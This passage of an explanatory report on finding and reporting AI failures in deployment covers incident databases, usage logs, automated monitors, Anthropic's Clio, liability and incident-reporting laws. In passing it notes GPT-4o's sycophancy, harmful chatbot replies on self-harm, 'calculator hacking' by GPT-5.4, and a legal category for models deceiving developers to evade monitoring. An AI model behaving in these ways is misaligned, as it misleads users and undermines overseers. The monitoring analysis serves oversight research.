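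These databases also cover all AI systems, which makes them hard to use for evaluating any one system. Dai and colleagues mention an entry about police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. The entry concerns what the police did rather than a particular mistake by the software.

Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples in a year. One can write the number as a product of three factors:

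recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The increase in reported incidents could come from people using AI more, AI becoming more dangerous, or journalists becoming more interested. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from "exposure", their term for the opportunity for harm to occur.

The method starts with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and what period it covers. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods. Official figures are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer. Otherwise, the analyst divides harm by exposure in each period and compares the results to see whether each use has become more or less dangerous.

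The main example concerns American users who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The harm is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

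On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", although they stress that total harm grew. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave this classification a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for the possibility that the trend can't be classified and 10% for the possibility that both exposure and the risk per conversation are rising.

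The AI Incident Database alone would have given a very different result. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When a language model added up the cases described in each entry, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One was about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The other was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the company's decision to publish that statistic made the harm appear thousands of times more common.

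The separate estimates avoid this absurdity, but they are also unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of undesired answers from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations and applied it to all conversations of this kind with any company's chatbot. The figure of 4 million is therefore probably much too high. They argue correctly that a stable bias cancels out in a comparison of two periods, but this bias may not have been stable, because OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over these years. In its work on psychosis and mania, OpenAI had also found a smaller improvement in real traffic than in difficult tests. The risk per conversation may therefore have fallen less than the table suggests.

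Better usage data would help with all of this, and developers have most of it. It would not help to discover new kinds of failure, because the analyst has to name a harm before estimating it, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Once someone has noticed a failure, their method can show whether it is becoming more dangerous.

### Noise, manipulation, virality and silence

Dai and colleagues accept that reports are flawed data, but they treat the common objections as design problems rather than reasons to give up on reports.

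Noise is the least serious of these problems. Many reports will be mistaken or trivial, but errors that affect all models equally usually make a real difference between models look smaller rather than create a false one. In the example of invented doses, suppose another 2% of the reports on every model mentioned the problem by mistake. The shares would rise to 8% and 3%, and the ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.7, which is still high enough to prompt an investigation.

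Manipulation is more dangerous because it pushes the result in one direction. If 10 of 1,000 reports on a model mention invented doses, 100 fake reports would raise that share from 1% to 10% and the ratio from 1 to 10. Groups of internet users already organise false reviews of films and games. Dai and colleagues respond that a scheme can reward honest reporting and verify a selection of reports. Verification is fairly easy for a developer, which may be able to compare a report with the stored conversation. An outside organisation could ask for a transcript and try to reproduce the failure, but transcripts are easy to forge and models don't always give the same answer twice.

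Virality also affects which failures get noticed on social media. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter helped establish GPT-4o's sycophancy as a general problem, while Reddit threads about users' delusions remained a collection of personal stories. They acknowledge that this is speculation and that the delusions were harder to fix. A dedicated reporting channel would give a dull but serious failure the same weight as a funny one, though publicity would still influence who used it. According to *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026), even VAERS receives extra reports when a vaccine is in the news.

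Analysing ordinary posts can partly avoid the bias towards viral ones. Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone monitoring Reddit at the time could have spotted the increase almost immediately, but the posts alone couldn't show how many users were affected or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

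Underreporting is the hardest objection to answer. People may not know that they can report, or may find it too much trouble, and some groups report less than others. If a group suffers twice as much harm as average but files half as many reports per case, its over-representation among reports is 2 × ½ = 1, and the test of Dai, Gradu and colleagues would not flag it. More reports with the same bias wouldn't help. Their test also flags larger groups sooner than smaller ones with the same over-representation.

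Dai and colleagues reply that more people would report if the forms were easier, and that statisticians can estimate how reporting differs between groups. They also suggest accepting reports from people who don't use the system, such as patients or users' families. This would help the clinic's patients only if they knew that an AI had drafted their records and that the dose was wrong. The nurse could find out more by asking them on Thursday how many tablets they had taken since Monday.

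## Monitoring and logging of AI systems in use

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use, and it doesn't depend on anyone asking or complaining. It relies mostly on logs, which are stored records of what a system received, produced and did. A log can supply the exact wording that complaints usually leave out. But several organisations may each keep part of the record, and the one looking for a failure may not have the part that shows it.

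### Who holds which records

So far the rural clinic's note-taker has had a single developer, but many such products run on another company's model. If this one does, the three organisations might hold these records:

| Record | Model developer | Maker of the note-taker | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation and draft note | Only if the contract lets it keep them | Yes | The draft |
| Model version | Yes | The version it ordered | Rarely |
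| Tool actions, such as sending a prescription | The model's request | The request and the result | The prescription |
| The doctor's corrections | No | Those made inside the product | Yes |
| What happened to the patient | No | No | In part |

Contracts and settings vary, so the records may be divided differently for another product. The patient has none of these records, though she knows how many tablets she took.

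*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, cites research indicating that a developer doesn't learn how a deployer's customers use its model unless the deployer finds out and passes the information on. The deployer's logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers can also prevent sharing.

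Private accounts leave a different gap. If a doctor pastes a hospital letter into a chatbot on her own phone, the clinic has no log of the conversation. The chatbot's developer may have all of it without knowing that the user is a doctor, or that she will copy the answer into a patient's record.

The developer of a downloadable model, often called open-weight, may have no logs of its use, because people can run the model on their own computers. These users could log everything themselves, but the developer has no means of collecting those logs. The developer also can't withdraw a faulty model that people have already downloaded.

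### Following one wrong instruction

Suppose the note-taker again turns "twice, on rounds" into "twice daily", and the doctor signs the draft, which puts it in the patient's record. A month later the clinic refers the patient to a hospital, where a different company's AI summarises the record for the ward staff.

The maker of the note-taker has the first chance to catch the error, because it holds both the dictation and the draft. A monitor that compared them would detect that the doctor never said "daily". That is some evidence of an error, but doctors often leave out words, so the monitor would also flag every correct note in which "one, twice" had become "one tablet twice daily".

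Only the doctor knows what she meant. If she misses an error in the note, the product might still log that she signed a long note after three seconds. That suggests she didn't read the note, but not that it was wrong.

Once the note is in the record, the clinic can compare it with the patient's previous prescription for two doses a week, which the maker doesn't have. A simple rule that flags any sudden sevenfold increase would catch the error without any AI, if someone had set it up.

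The error becomes harder to see at the hospital. The summary repeats "twice daily" because the record contains it, so a monitor that checks summaries against their sources would find nothing wrong. The ward staff now have two documents that agree. A pharmacist might still question the dose, or a nurse might ask the patient what she takes at home.

If a patient comes to harm, the hospital will know the outcome but may not know that an AI drafted the original clinical note. At one of NIST's workshops, a participant asked whether there was "some way to backtrack" after a harm. Hospitals could do so if each draft kept an identifier in the record that linked it to the dictation, the model version and any edits. But according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the times and details of activity can help outsiders work out who a user is, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing.

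### Automated monitors for known failures

An automated monitor is a grader that runs on live traffic. The developer describes a failure to a model, or trains a smaller classifier on examples, and the monitor scores each turn of a conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the reply or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewers' decisions show how often the monitor is wrong, and the developer can move the threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but causes more false alarms.

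The false alarms that complicate testing for rare failures also affect monitors. Suppose a failure occurs in 35 of every 100,000 turns, which is about how often GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking. The monitor catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

real failures flagged = 0.90 × 35 ≈ 32

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,965 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are real = 32 / 1,032 ≈ 3%

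If the product handles a million turns a day and each flag takes two minutes to check, the developer needs about 43 full-time reviewers. They will spend 97% of their time on false alarms. For half the flags to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary turn in 3,200.

A second monitor that checks only the flagged turns can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and their mistakes are independent, about 38 flags remain per 100,000 turns, and 74% of them are real. However, the pair misses 19% of failures, compared with 10% for the first monitor alone. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because two monitors built on similar models will probably flag the same harmless conversations, and the second will then remove few of the first one's false alarms.

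In principle, the developer can still estimate prevalence from the number of flags by correcting for the monitor's errors:

prevalence = (share of turns flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula correctly gives 35 per 100,000. But if the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the formula gives 147 per 100,000. Having people read a random sample of flags works better. In 1,000 flags they would find about 30 real failures, enough to estimate the rate of detected failures to within about a third, but the sample would not show how many failures the monitor missed.

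A monitor may also give normal readings throughout a failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives two possible reasons: either a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it, or none of the available signals differs between a working system and a failing one. The wrong dose is an example of the first for the clinic, which could compare prescriptions. For the model developer it is much closer to the second, because the developer can't tell from its logs what the doctor meant.

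Bajaj classified 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and counted 53% as silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small, and one independent researcher assembled it. It also contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so the silent share of all failures could be much higher.

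One of Bajaj's examples shows that keeping records isn't enough. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system and a piece of conventional software, produced false discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. The Post Office logged and audited the system's output, but its audits were based on the assumption that the output was correct.

### Clio

Monitors of this kind need a description of a failure to detect it. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations" (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), to reveal uses of its Claude chatbot that nobody had thought to describe.

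Claude first reads each conversation in a sample and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. The answer might be "drafting a complaint to a landlord", without names or an address. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into clusters. It picks a set of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. It also groups the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and zoom in on the thousands of clusters within them.

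When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the analyst never sees a conversation. Claude leaves private details out of both its answers and the cluster summaries. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude does a final check to remove clusters whose summaries still contain private information.

To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in several languages. Clio put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can identify what people talk about, at least when each chat was written around one topic, but not that it can find failures.

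In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the clusters that reached the analyst contained private information. This is encouraging, but the test covered few clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from cluster summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, 5,000 conversations could form at most 100 clusters. By the 3/n rule, finding no private information in 100 clusters would show only that fewer than about 3% of clusters contain it.

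Clio is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about $490 per million.

Clio has worked best at finding patterns across many accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster led staff to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic also ran Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it knew it couldn't anticipate every risk.

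Clio can also reveal mistakes in ordinary monitors. The team had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked only for a translation. But the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't expose mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

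Clio would be almost useless for finding the clinic's error. Anthropic's research with it excludes business customers, which would rule out a product like the note-taker. Even if Anthropic included them, the wrong note would be one of many in a large cluster with a title like "draft medical notes". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare behaviour, show what people do after a conversation, or prove that a pattern is absent.

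### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). The company had already let outsiders use the data to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, the evaluator that later placed staff inside the company. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only clusters and counts. The pilot gave METR a partial view of how people use the product, but its later arrangement with Anthropic does not cover product use.

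The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Evaluators could use such a finding to decide which situations to test. To find out how much time Claude saves, METR had it estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR then checked this kind of estimate against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two correlated.

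Most questions have no such external check, and a badly worded one can put conversations in the wrong categories. Anthropic's researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations.

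Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how such errors arise. If researchers ask Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favoured descriptions of harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to offer "nothing notable" as a possible answer, and warns against drawing conclusions about harm from questions without that option. Researchers who ignored this advice could easily report that most conversations contain a problem.

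Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters from all three studies and two weeks to try to identify users. The researchers identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster in future. The audit is mainly evidence that the attacks the team tried do not identify users. Tamkin and colleagues had already said that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries.

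OpenAI's search for unknown misalignments is a related method that looks for failures instead of topics. It uses a model to read users' responses to a reply, so it would be more likely to find the wrong dose, but only if the doctor noticed the error and complained to the note-taker.

### What practitioners told NIST

Anthropic can run such a system because it has the conversations, the models and the staff. Rao and colleagues describe the situation of a much wider range of organisations. In April and May 2025, NIST's testing centre held three workshops, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. The report puts the total at over 250 participants, although the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring.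 The note-taker would raise questions in each:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Are the notes still accurate after a model update? |
| Operational | Does the service keep running during busy hours? |
| Human factors | Do doctors read the drafts before signing? |
| Security | Could an attacker make it reveal another patient's details? |
| Compliance | Does recording consultations follow the law? |
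| Large-scale impacts | Does widespread use leave patients better off? |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic. That would fit the medical studies described earlier, where many failures arose in the interaction between the system and its users.

The most important gap in measuring failures is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer. In live use, this record is often late, expensive or never made. At the clinic, for example, nobody writes a second, perfect note to check the first against.

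Fragmented logs are another obstacle. When a product runs across many computers and services, engineers struggle to combine the records into one account of what happened. In the clinic's case, the records also belong to different companies.

User feedback is biased, so it doesn't fill these gaps. One participant said that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, or only unhappy people respond. Others pointed to the lack of agreed standards, the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff. A participant also complained that it is often unclear what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly.

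The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so it misses later tools. Its open questions are still informative, because they include who should do the monitoring and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

### When accurate records don't support a conclusion

Better logs wouldn't remove every problem, because a record can be accurate and still not answer the question that someone uses it for. Suppose two note-takers each write 1,000 notes, and both companies log every correction:

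| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes | 60 | 40 |
| Share that doctors correct | 50% | 90% |
| Corrections in the log | 30 | 36 |
| Errors left in patients' records | 30 | 4 |

Product A makes more mistakes than the other product and leaves over seven times as many in patients' records, yet it could advertise itself as the more accurate of the two because it has fewer corrections.

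*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) would call this a construct mismatch, because corrections aren't the same as errors. The paper identifies three other ways sound operational data can mislead, using self-driving cars as its main example.

American regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated driving, but the counts don't account for how far each company's cars drive. AI incident databases are similarly limited by a lack of data on how much each system is used. Serious crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

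A fair comparison also requires matching conditions. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving the car. A company that tested on quiet streets would tend to report fewer of them than one that tested in city traffic. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports describe each company's own testing and aren't comparisons between companies.

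Finally, the organisation that collects the data decides what counts as an event and what to leave out. The company whose system is being compared often has the best data. An analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver could calculate crash rates per mile only because Waymo had the mileage records. Lin and colleagues don't reject such work, but they want its methods to be open to inspection and independent researchers to repeat it where possible.

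Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down what they are comparing before they interpret the data. For the two note-takers, this might be the number of wrong doses left in signed records per 1,000 prescriptions at rural clinics. A pharmacist would judge a random sample from each product without knowing which is which. Writing this down would rule out a comparison of correction logs. The proposal is an argument about method, and they haven't tested whether it leads to better decisions.

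### How much to record

The case for fuller logs is strongest when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If a clinic keeps the dictation, the AI's draft, the edits and the model version, staff can trace an error months later, and evaluators may be able to replay the case on the next model. Almost any detail might turn out to be relevant, so the same argument could justify keeping nearly everything. But each additional record can also leak, and a recording of a consultation may reveal an illness that the patient has told nobody else about.

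Logs also record how staff work. The time a doctor spends on each draft helps show whether doctors still check the notes, but a manager could use it to discipline her. Doctors who learn of this may leave each note on the screen for 30 seconds before signing, so they would appear to have read it carefully when they had not. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure loses its value once people have a reason to influence it.

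Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety investigations, with different privacy protections for each. In research, nobody can trace a cluster back to its conversations, which gives users considerable protection but prevents researchers from checking a doubtful result. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They needed that access to ban the spam network. Such access is also a form of surveillance, although Anthropic limits it to a small number of employees and says it doesn't ban accounts automatically on the basis of clusters. Civil society groups that Anthropic consulted also discussed the concern that governments might seek access to such data.

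For the note-taker, I think the fullest log should stay at the clinic. The clinic already holds the patient's record, which it needs to recognise the error, while the maker needs to know only that its product turned "twice, on rounds" into "twice daily". A small rural clinic probably has nobody to look for such patterns, so the maker would have to supply software that runs on the clinic's own computers and compares new prescriptions with old ones. When the software finds a sudden change, it could prompt the doctor to check the dose and choose whether to send the maker those few words without the patient's name.

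## Incentives and legal duties to report failures

The clinic's software can ask the doctor whether to report a wrong note to the maker, but she may have little reason to agree. Suppose the report takes 20 minutes of her time, which costs the clinic $40, and a corrected product saves $10 a year at each clinic whose customs confuse the current one. If there are 50 such clinics, the report saves them $500 a year in total, but the clinic that makes it saves only $10 a year. That clinic will probably report only out of goodwill or because somebody requires it.

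The maker may lose money by disclosing the error. If 1,000 clinics each pay it $5,000 a year and 2% of them leave after an announcement, it loses $100,000 a year, and some patients may sue. It can avoid both by quietly correcting the product in the next update. New notes will then be right, but the wrong doses will stay in patients' records, and competitors whose products have the same flaw won't learn about it.

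Companies sometimes publish embarrassing details about their failures, but they have much less reason to do so when nobody outside the company has noticed one. OpenAI published its fairly candid account of the GPT-4o update after users' complaints had already made the failure public.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful. Under liability, a company that causes harm must compensate the victims. Under safety regulation, the government sets requirements in advance that apply whether or not harm occurs. His comparison depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

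Companies tend to know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which is usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. This is true of the note-taker, since no regulator knows what "rounds" means at one clinic. The threat of a lawsuit gives the maker and the clinic a reason to look for errors, but it can't make them guard against an error that neither has thought of. For biological weapons, governments may know more than developers because they have classified information.

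The next two conditions often favour regulation. In simplified form, what a company expects to pay for a harm is:

expected payment = chance of harm × chance of a successful suit × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a $40,000-a-year precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so the precaution is worthwhile. If victims sue successfully in only one case in four, the company expects to pay $25,000 a year and has no financial reason to take the precaution. The same is true if every suit succeeds but the company has only $3 million, because it then expects to pay $30,000 a year.

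The largest AI developers could pay for most individual injuries, though perhaps not for a catastrophe. A small company that builds a note-taker on someone else's model could go bankrupt after one serious case.

Lawsuits are unlikely when the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only after a long delay or is hard to trace to its cause. A patient who learns that an AI drafted her medical record must still find out whether a mistake in it came from the model, the product or the doctor who signed the note. Suits are more likely when the victim or their family has the transcript. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT.

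Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after a harm, while regulators have to supervise everyone. The difference is small for the few developers of the most capable models but very large for the thousands of products built on those models.

Shavell concluded that society should usually use both liability and regulation. For AI, his framework supports regulating catastrophic risks, where the harm might exceed any company's assets. It is less helpful for ordinary failures such as wrong doses, because regulators lack local knowledge and victims often can't sue.

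Liability can make companies more careful, which was Shavell's concern, but it can also make them report less. Suppose a company has already caused $10 million in harm, and a public report would raise the chance of a successful suit from 25% to 75%. Reporting would raise the amount the company expects to pay from $2.5 million to $7.5 million, so staying silent saves it an expected $5 million. A reporting duty therefore needs either a penalty large enough to outweigh this saving or some protection for those who report.

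### Insurance premiums as a signal

A liability insurer has to price the risk of AI errors. Like the price of tin in Hayek's example, a premium combines scattered facts into one number. If an insurer offers a clinic cover for one AI note-taker at $1,400 a year and for another at $4,000, the clinic can tell which one the insurer considers riskier without testing either.

An insurance premium can be only as informative as the claims used to set it, so harms that never lead to a claim don't affect it. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with one chance in 500 per year of a $500,000 claim. The insurer expects two claims a year, or $1,000 per clinic, and adds its costs and profit to set the premium. If a model update doubles the risk, the expected number rises to four. But four or more claims would occur by chance in about one year in seven even if the risk had not changed. The insurer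 would therefore need several years of claims to be confident that the risk had risen, and by then the maker would have updated the model many times.

Insurers may also decline to price the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Customers can tell from an exclusion that insurers are wary, but not which products are good or bad.

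An insurer may be more useful for the information it gathers than for the premium it charges. It can require clinics to keep logs or to check prescriptions against earlier ones, and it sees claims from many clinics that don't share information with each other. However, clinics that expect a higher premium after a claim have a reason not to report small failures.

### Protecting people who report

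American aviation has reduced this fear for one group. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety incidents in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database, and sends the reporter a dated slip as proof of filing.

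The FAA can't use pilots' reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report, unlike the doctor at the clinic.

A similar scheme for AI would have to address the fear of lawsuits. Pilots worry about the regulator, but the clinic and the maker of the note-taker worry more that patients will sue. Shielding them from lawsuits would encourage reports but could leave the people they harmed without compensation. American patient safety law offers a compromise. Since 2005 it has kept certain reports that hospitals send to safety organisations out of most court cases, while patients can still use the original medical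 records. The patient could therefore sue over the wrong dose, but couldn't use the clinic's analysis of the mistake as evidence.

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. In 2023, a group of them found that GPT-3.5, if told to repeat one word forever, would eventually output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Other researchers might have kept quiet, because developers' terms of service often forbid such experiments, and a developer can close researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them.

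*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing practices from computer security. Researchers would file flaw reports in a standard format and follow agreed rules, such as not exposing other people's data. In return, developers would promise not to sue or ban anyone who followed the rules, a protection known as a "safe harbour". A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

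This would help most with failures that an outsider can reproduce in a chat window. It would do little for the clinic's error, which a researcher would have no reason to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested from experts, also supports safe harbours for outside evaluators. The law that California passed three months later protects employees who report dangers but offers outside researchers no safe harbour.

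### What the law requires

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that require AI companies to report serious failures, but several of the duties had not yet taken effect:

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from | Who else can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the European AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Deployers and users, through the developer's channels |
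| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national authority | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers must report; anyone can complain |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 | The public |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 | The public |
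| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer to the emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 | Employees who manage safety risks |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to covering every step from logging a failure to creating a new test. These systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 12 of the AI Act requires them to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and then to the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to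 collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate serious incidents and report them. The report is due within 2 days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death, and 15 days in most other cases. The Act's risk management rules also require the provider to use monitoring data when it reassesses the system's risks. This is the clearest legal route from a failure in use to a better test, although the Act doesn't require a specific new test after each incident.

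None of this applies yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the duties for most listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Even then, the clinic's note-taker might not be covered, because a product that only drafts records may not count as high-risk. If it counts as a medical device, its maker would instead report most injuries under existing device rules.

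An incident also has to cause harm, though the harm can be indirect. The European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 give the example of a system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A wrong note that made a patient seriously ill would probably qualify on the same reasoning, but a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time would not.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A Code of Practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others, gives the details. A summary of these laws by METR (2026) lists deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also tell deployers and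 users how to report incidents.

Besides a prompt notice, the Code requires the developer to explain the root cause, the chain of events and any patterns its monitoring detected. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An evaluator who received such a report could probably write a test from it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires far less. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the prompt, the model version or the cause, so a developer can comply without giving enough information to reproduce the failure.

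SB 53 covers only four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation, if this leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

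A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Wrong doses at 60 clinics wouldn't qualify, even if 60 patients were seriously injured. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would count only if OpenAI's models had also deceived the company in the way described above.

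Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers' copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

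The office must publish anonymised totals every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027, so outsiders will not see how much companies reported until the law's first year has ended.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. In the example above, not reporting was worth $5 million to the developer. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models less closely will have less to report. The California Legislature partly addressed this by protecting employees who handle safety risks when they report certain dangers to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting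 channel.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they respond to incidents and when they revise their plans. They must follow that framework, but they decide whether an incident leads to a new test.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, requires the same four pieces of information. The main difference from California's law is its 72-hour deadline. Developers must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This makes it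 harder to delay a report by waiting for certainty. The Act creates no private right of action, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so people harmed by an unreported failure can't sue under it.

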